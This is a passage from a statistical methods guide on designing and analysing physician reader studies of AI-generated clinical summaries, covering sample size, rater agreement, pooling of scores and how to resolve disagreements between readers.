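Doubling the cases or doubling the readers doubles the number of scores, but the gain in precision depends on the type of document. For radiology reports, adding cases barely improves precision. Even with infinitely many cases, the standard error would be 0.70, because the scores would still come from the same five radiologists. For progress notes, adding readers helps almost as little, because readers all favor the model to about the same degree.

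When doctors' preferences differ, extra readers also give a better estimate of how much those preferences vary. Five readers give a poor estimate of the spread among all radiologists, so the confidence interval has to extend more than the usual two standard errors on each side. For the radiology reports, the average was 2.8 points, and the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.0 points with five readers and 1.2 with ten.

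A reader variance estimated from five people is imprecise. The radiology figure of 2.47 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.8 to 22, and the true value for progress notes could be as high as 2, which would make readers the main source of uncertainty there too. It is safer to plan for a reader variance well above zero, even if a pilot study finds none.

### Rare and dangerous errors

To find rare errors, adding summaries is nearly always better than adding readers, because readers can't find an error that none of the sampled summaries contains. If a model makes a life-threatening mistake in one out of every 200 summaries, a sample of 100 has a 39 percent chance of including at least one such mistake, and a sample of 500 has a 92 percent chance.

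If readers find no dangerous errors in n summaries, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At that rate, a sample of n summaries would contain no dangerous errors only about 5 percent of the time. For example, if 3 percent of summaries contain a dangerous error, the chance of finding none in 100 summaries is 0.97^100, or about 0.048. To rule out a rate above 1 percent, a team needs about 300 summaries with no dangerous errors.

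In this rule, n is the number of different summaries. If five readers each check the same 100 summaries, they produce 500 scores, but the limit is still 3 percent, not 0.6 percent. The limit is correct only if readers notice every dangerous error. If they catch only 70 percent, the limit for 100 summaries rises to about 4.3 percent. Adding a second reader helps, because two such readers who miss errors independently would together catch 91 percent.

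Comparing two error rates also takes many cases. Van Veen and colleagues found invented information in 5 percent of the model's samples and 12 percent of the experts'. A new study would need about 250 summaries from the model and 250 from experts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Most reader studies are too small to detect even a halving of the rate of serious errors.

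### Sharing the cases among readers

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes the fully crossed design as the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases. That is true partly because it collects the most scores. Readers' time usually limits the size of a study, though, so comparing designs that require the same amount of work is more useful.

Suppose ten readers each have time for 50 pairs of summaries. They could all score the same 50 pairs. They could score 250 pairs, with two of the ten readers assigned to each, or 500 pairs with one reader each. Using the variances from the previous calculations, these are the results for completeness, along with the highest rate of dangerous errors that a clean sample would leave possible:

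| Design | Standard error, radiology reports | Standard error, progress notes | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs, ten readers each | 0.60 | 0.66 | 6% |
| 250 pairs, two readers each | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.2% |
| 500 pairs, one reader each | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.6% |

The middle design is often the best compromise because it gets most of the benefit of the larger sample and still measures agreement. With a single-reader ICC of 0.25, the interval would be roughly 0.23 wide, compared with 0.20 in the crossed design. Researchers should vary which readers they pair. If the same two doctors always work together, nobody can tell whether their low scores come from strict readers or poor summaries.

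A grid with missing scores is harder to analyze because the usual mean squares are not straightforward to calculate when readers vary from case to case (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025, *How to estimate intraclass correlation coefficients for interrater reliability*). An earlier version of that paper, *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, recommended maximum likelihood for continuous scores. This method finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, and it can use every score without filling in the missing ones. If each case has an entirely different group of readers, the simpler one-way model applies. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2024) covers how to choose a sample size for it.

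Researchers can't estimate agreement between readers unless at least two readers score the same summary. Golchini and colleagues assigned only one reader to each of their 99 emergency visits. They could still use a statistical model to estimate how much the 21 readers differed in strictness, because most readers scored several cases and some gave consistently lower scores than others. The standard deviation between readers was about 0.65 to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Two readers picked at random would therefore differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points on average, which is about as large as the AI model's 0.78-point advantage in accuracy.

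That doesn't cancel the advantage, because each reader scored both versions. But the study can't show whether a second reader would have preferred the same version. The estimated variance between cases was zero, which Golchini and colleagues attributed to having only one reader per case. The zero estimate isn't evidence that all the summaries were equally good.

Giving some cases a second reader would be a partial remedy. With 50 such cases and an ICC of 0.25, the confidence interval would run from roughly zero to 0.5. That is too imprecise to publish as a measure of reliability, but it would at least show if readers agreed very well.

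### How researchers have chosen their numbers

Few studies of summaries explain their sample size, but *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* does. It calculates that each reader had to complete at least 84 evaluations for 80 percent power and a precision of 0.1, assuming at least five readers and an even spread of scores from 1 to 5.

The study cites kappaSize, a software package that calculates sample sizes for studies using kappa, but its main result was an ICC. The sample size was still reasonable. With five readers and 84 summaries, the ICC formula gives a margin of about ±0.1, whether the single-reader ICC is 0.57, as implied by the study's results, or 0.25.

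Their article also mixes up summaries and scores. It reports that seven physicians "evaluated 779 summaries" and mentions nearly 800 patient summaries in the discussion. But the collection contained only 200 summaries, so 779 must be the number of evaluations, with several readers scoring the same text. The relevant number for estimating how often a model makes rare errors is 200.

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) draws on a review of 142 studies to offer a more widely applicable framework, QUEST, for planning an evaluation, carrying it out, resolving disagreements and reviewing the scores. QUEST stands for five groups of qualities to evaluate: how good the information is, how well the model understood the request and reasoned about it, how it expresses itself, whether it could do harm, and whether users can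 trust it.

Tam and colleagues recommend at least 130 samples for clinical decision support and for answering patients' questions, and 100 for other uses such as medical education. They also use 130 in a worked example on summaries of emergency department notes. They based that number on the 75th percentile of sample sizes in the studies they reviewed, not on a power calculation, so it reflects what the larger studies did. Readers can't easily check it because the table the paper cites for it lists medians, means and standard deviations but not the 75th percentile.

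Past studies are a weak guide to how many samples are needed, because money limited their size. In the reviewed studies of clinical decision support, the median was 22 samples and two human evaluators, the lowest number of evaluators for any common use. Tam and colleagues point out how low this is for such a high-risk use, and suggest that qualified experts are hard to find and expensive.

The suggested number of readers is also inconsistent. The general advice is six for clinical uses, but the example about emergency notes gives the framework's minimum as seven and uses four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist.

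Six readers and 130 summaries would be plenty for measuring agreement. With a single-reader ICC of 0.25, the confidence interval would be about 0.15 wide. But the standard error of the difference between model and physician on radiology reports would be 0.68, not much better than the 0.75 in the ten-physician study. Even if readers found no dangerous errors in the 130 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, which is a lot for a tool that might write thousands of summaries a month.

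### What the reading costs

The junior physicians in the PDSQI-9 study took a median of 10.93 minutes per evaluation, including the time to read the notes. At that pace, five readers who each score the same 100 summaries would need about 91 hours in total, or 18 hours per reader. The seven readers in the emergency example would need about 166 hours in total to each score all 130 summaries.

These figures are only rough guides. The middle half of the evaluations took between 8 and 15 minutes, and the two senior physicians were slightly faster, with a median of 9.82 minutes. Short radiology reports take much less time than several long notes. Comparing two summaries of the same patient takes longer than scoring one, but less than twice as long, because the reader reads the notes only once. A pilot with a few cases will give a better estimate than any published figure.

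Every new evaluation means reading the notes again, so adding readers takes about as much reading time as adding cases. The study team must also recruit and train any new readers, and extract and prepare the records for any new cases. If a hospital has only five willing specialists, adding cases may be the only way to enlarge the study, and the hospital should then accept that the result mostly describes those five.

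A mixed design can cover more summaries in the same 91 hours. Ten readers could all score 20 shared summaries, and each could then score another 30 that nobody else sees. Each reader would work for about nine hours, and together they would cover 320 different summaries instead of 100. With the radiology variances, and pairs of summaries in place of single ones, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.75 to about 0.57. If readers found no dangerous errors, the highest plausible rate of such errors would fall from 3 percent to about 0.9 percent, before allowing for errors that a single reader misses. However, the mixed design would measure agreement less precisely. For a single-reader ICC of 0.25, the interval would be about 0.33 wide instead of 0.19.

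## Should scores be pooled across readers and tasks?

Averaging over readers is usually sensible if researchers also publish each reader's own average. Averaging over tasks helps only when the mix of tasks resembles the work the model would do. Adding the scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness into one total is rarely a good idea. Whatever they pool, researchers need to know how many independent observations they have, which is often far fewer than the number of scores.

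### What each kind of pooling hides

Pooling scores across readers cancels out many of their quirks, but it can make a divided panel look indifferent. In the ten-physician study, the pooled conciseness score for radiology reports was 0.0. Two of the five radiologists favored the model's impressions by an average of 1.2 points, while the other three favored the experts' by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.7.

Pooling over tasks gives a study one headline figure and an average based on more cases. In the study by Van Veen and colleagues, it meant 300 pairs of summaries instead of 100. But a good result on one task can hide a poor one on another. The study reports a significant overall gain in conciseness of 0.4 points, although the gain on radiology reports was zero. Van Veen and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the prompts. Those for patient questions and progress notes set a numerical limit,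 while the radiology prompt asked only for an impression "with minimal text". A developer could easily change that prompt, but would need the separate scores to see the problem.

Overall correctness, at 0.8, is also significant, but well over half of it comes from radiology. The score for progress notes alone, 0.4, is not significant. The model may still have been better than the experts on progress notes, because the score is only slightly lower than the significant 0.6 for patient questions and readers' answers about progress notes varied more. But a hospital that wants help with progress notes can't use the overall result as evidence that it was.

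The overall scores give each task equal weight because the researchers sampled 100 pairs from each. If progress notes made up 80 percent of a hospital's summaries and the other two tasks 10 percent each, the average for correctness would be about 0.55. With 80 percent radiology reports it would be about 1.5. (Both figures are calculated from the published task scores.)

Splitting the results too finely can leave too few summaries in a group to judge the model. Mehri and colleagues published the model's total scores for 12 departments of the Dutch hospital. The medians were all between 13.75 and 14.5 out of 15, but the lowest scores ranged from 13.5 in dentistry to 9 in neurology. (The article presents these lowest scores as the lower ends of interquartile ranges, but they are probably the ends of full ranges, since the lower quartile for the whole hospital was 13.) Neurology may need a closer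 look, but dentistry had only three summaries, which is too few to show that the model is especially good at dentistry.

Adding up scores for the three qualities is the hardest kind of pooling to justify. In the Dutch study, two sets of summaries had equal totals even though one was less complete and more concise than the other. Golchini and colleagues averaged accuracy, completeness and clinical utility into a composite, on which GPT-4o scored 0.63 points higher than the emergency physicians. That difference includes GPT-4o's lead in accuracy, which is the least trustworthy of the three because readers couldn't check what physicians had learned at the bedside.

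### What an "overall" ICC can mean

Van Veen and colleagues also report an overall ICC for each quality, such as 0.63 for completeness. This figure is harder to interpret than an overall average, because nobody can measure how closely a radiologist and a hospitalist agree if they never read the same summary.

An overall figure can be calculated by averaging the three tasks' ICCs or by stacking the three grids into one with 300 rows and five columns. In the stacked grid, the first column would contain Radiologist 1's scores for the first 100 rows and Hospitalist 1's for the other 200, as if they were the same person.

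Stacking can also make readers appear to agree when they don't. Suppose readers' scores for individual pairs vary at random around the task's average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The ICC within each task is then zero. If the average is +3 for one task and −3 for the other, the stacked grid has a variance of 9 between tasks and 9 from noise. The single-reader ICC rises to 0.50 and the five-reader ICC to 0.83, although readers still don't agree about the pairs within either task.

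In the ten-physician study, the simple averages of the task ICCs are 0.63, 0.54 and 0.37, close to the published 0.63, 0.56 and 0.38. Stacking would have given an estimated 0.68 or so for completeness, based on the published table, so the researchers probably did something close to averaging. Averaging avoids the false agreement, but no panel had a completeness ICC of 0.63. The radiologists' ICC was 0.45, and the hospitalists' were 0.67 and 0.77.

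### Why 1,500 answers are not 1,500 observations

For each quality, the physicians gave 1,500 answers about 300 pairs of summaries. Five readers who judge the same pair are reacting to the same omission or the same invented diagnosis, so their answers tend to resemble each other. The fifth answer about a pair adds less information than a first answer about a new one. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information about the average:

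effective number = number of answers / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of readers per pair and r is the single-reader ICC. If readers always agreed, r would be 1 and the 1,500 answers would be equivalent to only 300 independent ones. For overall completeness, r is about 0.25, so they are equivalent to about 740. The standard error of the average is then about 1.4 times as large as it would be with 1,500 independent answers.

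The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Van Veen and colleagues used, assumes independent observations. They describe testing the significance of "responses" and never mention first averaging the five answers for each pair. Their standard deviations suggest that they didn't. For all nine combinations of task and quality, the pooled standard deviation matches what the 500 individual answers would produce. For completeness on radiology reports it is 5.1, whereas the averages for the 100 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. This is strong evidence that they calculated the table from individual answers, but only indirect evidence that they ran the test on them.

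They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires a smaller p-value for significance when researchers run many tests. This makes chance findings less likely but doesn't account for answers that aren't independent.

The larger results remain clearly different from zero after a correction for shared pairs, but the smaller ones are less certain. For example, with ordinary standard errors, the average of 0.6 for conciseness on progress notes is 3.0 standard errors above zero if all 500 answers are independent, and 2.4 after allowing for shared pairs.

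The simplest remedy is to average the readers' scores for each case and analyze one number per case. Van Veen and colleagues could have run the same Wilcoxon test on 100 averages per task. This needs no special software and works well when every reader scores every case. However, it still ignores any correlation among the 100 answers that come from the same reader.

### Treating the five readers as a sample

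Adding cases can't average out one radiologist's general liking for the model's style. The readers differed most on completeness for radiology reports. Because the 500 answers there share pairs and readers, they are equivalent to about 47 independent answers.

A quick way to allow for differences between readers is to treat each reader's average as a single observation. The five readers' average completeness scores on radiology reports are 3.5, 3.6, 0.8, 4.7 and 1.4. Their mean is 2.8 and their standard deviation is 1.64, so the standard error is 1.64 / √5, or 0.73. With five observations, a 95 percent interval extends 2.776 standard errors either side of the mean, from 0.8 to 4.8.

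The last column below applies this calculation to the whole table. The column before it shows the result of averaging over readers first and treating only the cases as a sample. Both columns are reanalyses of rounded published figures, not results that Van Veen and colleagues report. The last column also assumes that their ICCs measure consistency.

| Quality | Task | Average | 95% interval: same five readers, new cases | 95% interval: new readers, same 100 cases |
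|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Radiology reports | 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 0.8 to 4.8 |
| | Patient questions | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.4 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| | Progress notes | 2.6 | 1.6 to 3.6 | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Correctness | Radiology reports | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| | Patient questions | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.6 |
| | Progress notes | 0.4 | −0.3 to 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.2 |
| Conciseness | Radiology reports | 0.0 | −0.5 to 0.4 | −1.6 to 1.5 |
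| | Patient questions | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.7 |
| | Progress notes | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 1.5 |

With the same five readers, seven of the nine intervals lie above zero, and these are the seven results that the researchers found significant. Treating the answers as independent therefore seems to have made little difference to which results were significant. Treating the readers as a sample leaves only four intervals above zero: all three for completeness, and the one for correctness on radiology reports.

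The intervals in the last column treat the 100 cases as fixed, so some are too narrow for a claim about new readers and new cases. Allowing for variation in both readers and cases widens the interval for completeness on progress notes to 1.6–3.6, because the model's advantage there varied a lot from note to note. This adjustment doesn't change which of the nine intervals lie above zero.

An interval that includes zero is weak evidence that the model has no advantage, because five readers give little statistical power. If the true average for conciseness on progress notes were 0.6, and readers in general varied as much as these five did, a study with five readers would have only about a 30 percent chance of producing an interval above zero. The calculation also assumes that readers' averages roughly follow a bell curve, and five readers are too few to check that. A Wilcoxon test on the five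 averages avoids that assumption, but its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625 even if all five readers favor the model.

The reanalysis supports the claim that the model's summaries were more complete. For correctness and conciseness, it mostly shows that the study had too few readers for us to conclude much about doctors in general.

### When the claim is only about these readers

Researchers can reasonably choose not to generalize to all doctors. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, a guide to planning imaging studies, describes three kinds of analysis: those that treat both readers and cases as samples, those that treat only the cases as a sample, and those that treat only the readers as a sample. It recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers and cases in general. With fewer, it advises treating the readers as fixed and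 limiting the conclusion to them.

*Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* shows that this choice can change which differences are significant. Four experienced chest radiologists and one resident judged the quality of CT images. The researchers first treated the readers as fixed, following advice to do so when readers are few or unrepresentative. When they repeated the analysis treating the readers as a sample, the intervals widened. For full-dose scans, one version of the deep-learning method was then no longer significantly better than the older method on two of the image-quality questions.

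Having few readers justifies making a narrower claim, but it doesn't justify reporting the narrower interval while keeping the broad claim. If a small hospital has five radiologists and all five took part, the fixed-reader analysis answers the hospital's question, since no other radiologists will use the tool. The claim that language models can outperform medical experts is much broader. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends that authors state which population their conclusions cover and why, and says they often don't.

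### Moderate agreement with a shared direction

Readers can disagree a good deal about individual summaries and still agree about which author is better. Camathias, Papp and colleagues (2026), in *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, compared summaries of 20 consultations with young patients who had knee problems. A pediatric orthopedic surgeon dictated one summary after each visit, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other from a transcript. Three orthopedic specialists listened to each recording and then scored both summaries blind on the Swiss school grading scale of 1 to 6.

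The surgeon's summaries averaged 5.2 for overall impression and ChatGPT's 4.5. The ICC was 0.64, which the researchers call moderate. They don't say whether it is for one reader or the average of three. If it is for the average, the figure for one reader is only 0.37. But all three readers favored the surgeon's summaries:

| Reader | Surgeon's lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
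| 1 | 0.65 | 0.28 to 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.13 to 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.48 to 1.26 |

The ICC measures how closely readers agree on each summary's score, but readers who disagree on scores can still agree on the lead. If three readers give a surgeon's summary 6, 5 and 4, and ChatGPT's version 5, 4 and 3, each reader puts the surgeon one point ahead. The three leads in the table, treated as a sample, average 0.70, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.1 (calculated here). Three readers can be enough to show which version scores higher if their leads differ this little.

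The published interval for the average lead, 0.5 to 0.9, is narrower. It is about as wide as 60 independent evaluations would give, but the 60 evaluations came from only 20 patients.

The three readers' shared preference makes Camathias and colleagues' finding more robust. The researchers argue that the variation in absolute ratings adds to this, but it does not. Readers can also share a bias. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT's style may have been recognizable, and if all three readers recognized and disliked it, their agreement would reflect that bias. The surgeon who led the study, who has more than 25 years of experience, wrote all the human summaries, so adding readers would not show whether other surgeons write equally good ones.

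Counting evaluations instead of summaries also makes the errors in this study hard to interpret. Camathias and colleagues report hallucinations in 7 of 60 evaluations, or 12 percent. Because each summary was evaluated three times, those 7 evaluations could represent between 3 and 7 of ChatGPT's 20 summaries (15 to 35 percent). Missing details about the patient's accident were reported in 21 evaluations, which could represent anywhere from 7 summaries to all 20.

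### Models that allow for both readers and cases

A mixed-effects model can allow for shared readers and shared cases at once, and unlike the simple averages above, it can handle gaps in the grid. For absolute ratings, a suitable model is:

score = general average + author effect + case effect + reader's strictness + reader's leaning + remainder

The study is meant to estimate the author effect, which is the difference in scores between the model's summaries and the physicians'. A reader's leaning is how much more or less that reader favors the model than other readers do. The analysis treats the cases and the readers' strictness and leanings as samples, estimates how much each varies, and widens the confidence interval to account for that variation.

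Published studies often don't account for differences in how much readers prefer one author over another. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* compares consent information written by a language model and by physicians, with three readers per text. Its statistical model has a term for each case, text and reader. The reader term accounts for differences in strictness but not in preference, so the interval may be too narrow for a claim about readers in general.

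Golchini and colleagues' model also doesn't estimate readers' leanings. With 21 readers they could have tried, although readers who scored only one or two cases would have contributed little.

Cases do not always have to be treated as a sample from a larger pool. The protocol *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* treats its five cases as fixed because the researchers chose them deliberately. The same reasoning applies to tasks. Radiology reports, patient questions and progress notes are specific summarization tasks, and a hospital wants a result for each.

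One statistical model can provide those separate results. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, analyzes all its ratings together but lets the gap between language models and clinicians differ from one quality to another. Researchers can also let the gap differ between tasks. The results can then still show that a language model is better at one thing and worse at another.

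These models usually treat the steps on a rating scale as equal. An ordinal model does not need this assumption because it estimates the odds that a score reaches each level. *Comparative Performance of AI Models and Clinicians in Evidence-Based Cardiovascular Disease Management* uses one, with terms for each question and each reader. The usual version assumes that a better author multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level. If 50 percent of physicians' summaries score 5 and 80 percent score at least 4, a factor of 1.5 in the AI's favor raises those shares to 60 and about 86 percent for the AI's summaries.

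That assumption fails if the AI writes both more excellent summaries and more dangerous ones, because its odds are then better at the top of the scale and worse at the bottom. The cardiovascular study tested the assumption before relying on it. Anyone who uses such a statistical model for correctness scores should do the same, since a single factor could hide the dangerous summaries as thoroughly as an average does.

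Radiology has had methods for this problem for decades. The most common is the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* still uses, treating both readers and cases as samples. The method starts from one performance figure for each reader with each kind of image. It includes a term for readers who do unusually well with one kind, the equivalent of a leaning, and accounts for everyone reading the same cases. The performance figure is usually a measure of diagnostic accuracy, which requires knowing who had the disease. In a summary study, each reader's average score could replace it.

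An example in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* shows how much the number of readers matters when they are treated as a sample. Five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta, the body's main artery, on two kinds of MRI from 114 patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy averaged 0.941 with one kind and 0.897 with the other, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a new study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five, and even 2,000 patients would be too few with three.

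## What should be done when readers disagree?

Suppose Reader A gives a summary 5 for completeness and Reader B gives it 2. Reader B may be stricter, or may have found an omission that Reader A missed. The scoring form may not specify whether an old operation counts as important, or the source notes may contradict themselves. The two readers may also want different things from a summary. Averaging the scores gives 3.5 in every case, which is reasonable for some of these causes but hides others.

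### Finding the cause

| Cause | Typical sign | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strictness | One reader scores lower throughout but ranks the summaries like the others | Compare scores within each reader, or retrain if summaries must meet a fixed standard |
| Vague instructions | Readers split over the same kind of item in many summaries | Rewrite the anchors and score again |
| An error one reader missed | The other reader changes the score on seeing the passage | Check the source notes and correct the score |
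| Ambiguous source notes | Disagreement is concentrated in a few cases | Consult the full record, or mark the item as undecidable |
| Different clinical priorities | Readers agree on the facts and stand by their scores | Report the disagreement |

Comparing readers' averages is the easiest way to check whether some are stricter than others. In the study by Afrasyab, one clinician accepted 26 of 50 answers (52 percent) and another accepted 35 of the same 50 (70 percent). If strictness were the only difference, the more lenient clinician would have accepted all 26 answers that the stricter one accepted, plus nine more. A difference in strictness can't explain any answer that only the stricter clinician accepted.

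Having readers score the same summaries twice shows how much of the remaining disagreement is inconsistency. Suppose the variance in scores is 0.50 after accounting for differences between summaries and in readers' strictness, and every reader scores 20 summaries again a month later. If the differences between a reader's old and new scores have a variance of 0.30, the noise in each score has a variance of 0.15, because both scores contribute equally to the difference. The other 0.35 comes from opinions that readers hold consistently. More careful reading would therefore remove at most 0.15 of the 0.50, or 30 percent.

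A reader who gives the same score twice can still be wrong. The reader may have stopped at page eight both times and missed the same nodule, or may have remembered the first score and repeated it. The most direct way to find out why two readers disagree is to show both of them the disputed passage in the source notes. A reader who hadn't seen the passage missed an error, while one who saw it but thought it didn't matter has a different view of what is important or a different understanding of the form.

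Comments can separate those two explanations, but only if readers write them in a usable way. Deschepper asked clinicians to mark the faulty text whenever they rejected an item, but many didn't follow the instructions, so nobody could analyze their comments systematically. A short menu of choices such as "contradicts the notes", "missing but important" and "the instructions don't say" would have been more dependable.

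In the Flemish study, 92 percent of the clinicians gave the same answer to the typical yes-or-no question about medical history content, but only 69 percent did so for medication content. With 31 clinicians, the lowest possible figure is 52 percent. Some of the disagreement came from the unclear medication instructions, so the team later held workshops to refine the prompt. One clinician agreed with the others much less than usual, possibly because of delays in starting and finishing the work. Leaving this clinician out did not significantly change the ICC, as one would expect in a panel of 31, but it could have done so in a panel of three.

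Disagreement can also be concentrated in particular cases. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), clinicians ranked analyses of diagnostic cases, and scores generally varied more between cases than between clinicians. Agreement on the rankings was very low in three cases and higher in others. The clinicians didn't all assess the same number of cases, so some of the difference may come from which clinicians ranked each case, but those three cases should still be examined first. The record in such a case may be contradictory, or the analyses may be about equally good, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

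Long notes make the cause of disagreement harder to identify. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, thoroughness scores varied more for longer notes. Readers may have overlooked facts or disagreed about which facts were important. Showing readers the omissions their colleagues found would distinguish between these causes. If most readers then lower their scores, they need more time or a search tool; otherwise, the definition of a "pertinent" omission needs revising.

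### The surgeons and the wrong dates

All these checks start from disagreement, so they can't reveal a mistake that readers share. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* contains an example. The researchers, mostly in Beijing, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to summarize the hospital stays of bypass surgery patients in Boston. Fifteen cardiac surgeons rated the same ten summaries from 1 to 5, which gave 150 case comparisons. They saw each AI summary beside the physician's own account of the stay and knew which was which.

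*Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports these results, except for the last column, which uses the inverse Spearman-Brown formula:

| Quality | Average score | ICC, 15 readers (95% interval) | ICC, one reader (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.79 | 0.62 (0.25 to 0.88) | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 3.56 | 0.77 (0.52 to 0.93) | 0.18 |
| Conciseness | 3.93 | 0.64 (0.29 to 0.89) | 0.11 |
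| Readability | 3.75 | 0.66 (0.34 to 0.89) | 0.11 |
| Global quality | 3.13 | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.88) | 0.10 |

The intervals are wide because there were only ten summaries. Even with 15 readers, the true agreement on completeness could be anywhere from poor to excellent. A single surgeon's scores were barely reliable for any of the qualities scored.

The surgeons agreed most about correctness, and many of their scores were very low, with 17 ones and 18 twos. An apparent problem with dates was the main reason for 14 of the ones and 12 of the twos. The AI summary and the physician's account gave different numbers of days between the operation and a later event, and the surgeons marked the AI down for this.

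The researchers then compared the dates in both versions with the timeline in the patient's record. They found no wrong dates in the ten AI summaries, but found wrong dates in four of the ten physicians' accounts. The mismatches were real, but the errors were in the physicians' accounts, which the surgeons had used as the standard.

Without the 26 mistakenly low ratings, the average score for correctness would rise from 3.56 to about 4.0 (calculated from the published figures). Those ratings may also have raised the ICC, because when readers mark down the same summaries for the same wrong reason, the differences between summaries look larger and more consistent. Another 15 surgeons given the same faulty accounts would probably have made the same mistake.

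Not every surgeon made this mistake. The surgeons gave 60 correctness ratings in the four cases with faulty accounts. If all the low ratings for dates came from those cases, 34 of the 60 ratings were 3 or higher. The surgeons who gave these higher ratings were right not to penalize the AI's dates, although some may never have checked them. Checking the record settled the question better than a vote among the surgeons would have.

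The recheck covered only dates and a few milestones, such as when the patient came off the ventilator, so it doesn't show that the summaries were correct in general. One of the other complaints concerned a summary in which the model had shortened "IV amio and lopressor" to "amiodarone". This left out a medication, because Lopressor is a different drug, but the researchers describe the change as a matter of standardized wording. The recheck also favored the AI, because the software had given the model a timeline built from the same kind of data that the researchers used for the recheck. A wrong date in those data would have passed unnoticed.

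The researchers also used a language model to help screen all 4,538 physicians' accounts, and flagged 288 (6.35 percent) for possible date errors. If that were the true rate, only about one in 400 random samples of ten would contain four or more faulty accounts. The screen therefore probably missed many errors, and the researchers call 6.35 percent a lower bound.

The basic safeguard is to give readers the source. In the study by Camathias and colleagues, specialists listened to the original recordings of knee consultations before scoring the summaries, so an error in the surgeon's summary could not become the standard for judging ChatGPT's. When a recording or complete record is too long for every reader to review, someone should at least check the disputed facts against it, along with any facts that all the readers agree on but that account for many of the low scores.

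### Choosing a remedy

Averaging works well when readers disagree because they score inconsistently. It also works well for differences in taste if the panel resembles the doctors who will use the summaries. It works badly when only one reader noticed an error. Four scores of 5 and one score of 1 average 4.2, which suggests a good summary with a minor flaw. If the reader who gave the 1 found a wrong dose, the other four should revise their scores.

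If readers disagree because the instructions are vague, researchers should **rewrite the anchors**. Readers then need to score the summaries again, because scores from two versions of a form shouldn't be averaged together. Researchers should also test agreement on new summaries, since readers may simply remember what the team decided about the old ones. Researchers can also go too far in pursuit of agreement. If the form defined a complete summary as one that mentions at least five diagnoses, readers would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would have little clinical value.

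A third reader can help with factual disputes, but how much depends on the reader's task. Suppose each reader has a 70 percent chance of noticing a serious error, independently of the others. If the third reader scores the summary without seeing the earlier comments and the majority wins, the panel catches 78 percent of such errors. If the third reader instead checks the passages that either of the first two marked, and always recognizes a real error, the panel catches 91 percent. Majority voting catches fewer because it rejects correct findings made by only one reader.

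*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which concerns medical questions rather than summaries, gives a rough idea of what a second opinion can add. Physicians answered 22 of 30 questions correctly (73 percent) when each question went to one physician, and 55 of 60 (92 percent) when each went to two and the researchers resolved any disagreement. The two sets of questions were different and small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

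Discussion is quicker than recruiting another reader, and it often reveals within a minute that someone misread a note. But a junior doctor may give way to a senior one, or the more talkative reader may win. It helps if readers point to evidence in the source notes before anyone argues for a score. Researchers can also count how often each reader changed their score. If the junior reader gave way in 18 of 20 disputes, someone else should review a few of them.

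**Reporting the disagreement** is best when readers accept the same facts but want different summaries. The radiologists who judged the CT impressions in Florida mostly rejected GPT-4.1's long versions, while the oncologists had no clear preference. Requiring the readers to agree on one score would have hidden this difference, and the result of a vote would have depended on how many doctors of each specialty the researchers had invited. Publishing a separate average for each specialty lets a hospital choose the right format for each department.

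### Calculate agreement before anyone talks

Agreement statistics assume that readers scored independently. Discussion removes that independence, so researchers need to save the original scores and calculate agreement from them.

In an invented example, two readers check 100 summaries for major errors. Each marks 20 summaries, but only ten of these are the same:

| | Reader 2 marks an error | Reader 2 marks none |
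|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 marks an error | 10 | 10 |
| Reader 1 marks none | 10 | 70 |

The readers agree on 80 of the 100 summaries. They would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. They then discuss the 20 disputed summaries until they agree on every one, which raises kappa to 1 but shows only that they finished the discussion. A hospital that plans to have one doctor check each summary needs to know the kappa from before the discussion, because it measures how well readers agree when they work separately.

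Averaging two independent scores partly cancels their random errors, but averaging scores given after a discussion may not, because both may contain the same error. Researchers can still use the agreed scores as their best judgment of each summary. They should also report how well the readers agreed before discussion, how many scores changed and the rule for settling disputes.

### Adding a language model to the panel

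A language model could serve as the third reader, since it can score a summary in seconds. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested how well models score the PDSQI-9 summaries. They gave models the patient's notes, the summary, the scoring form and the specialty of the doctor who would receive the summary. They used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing, and compared the median score of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of the same model.

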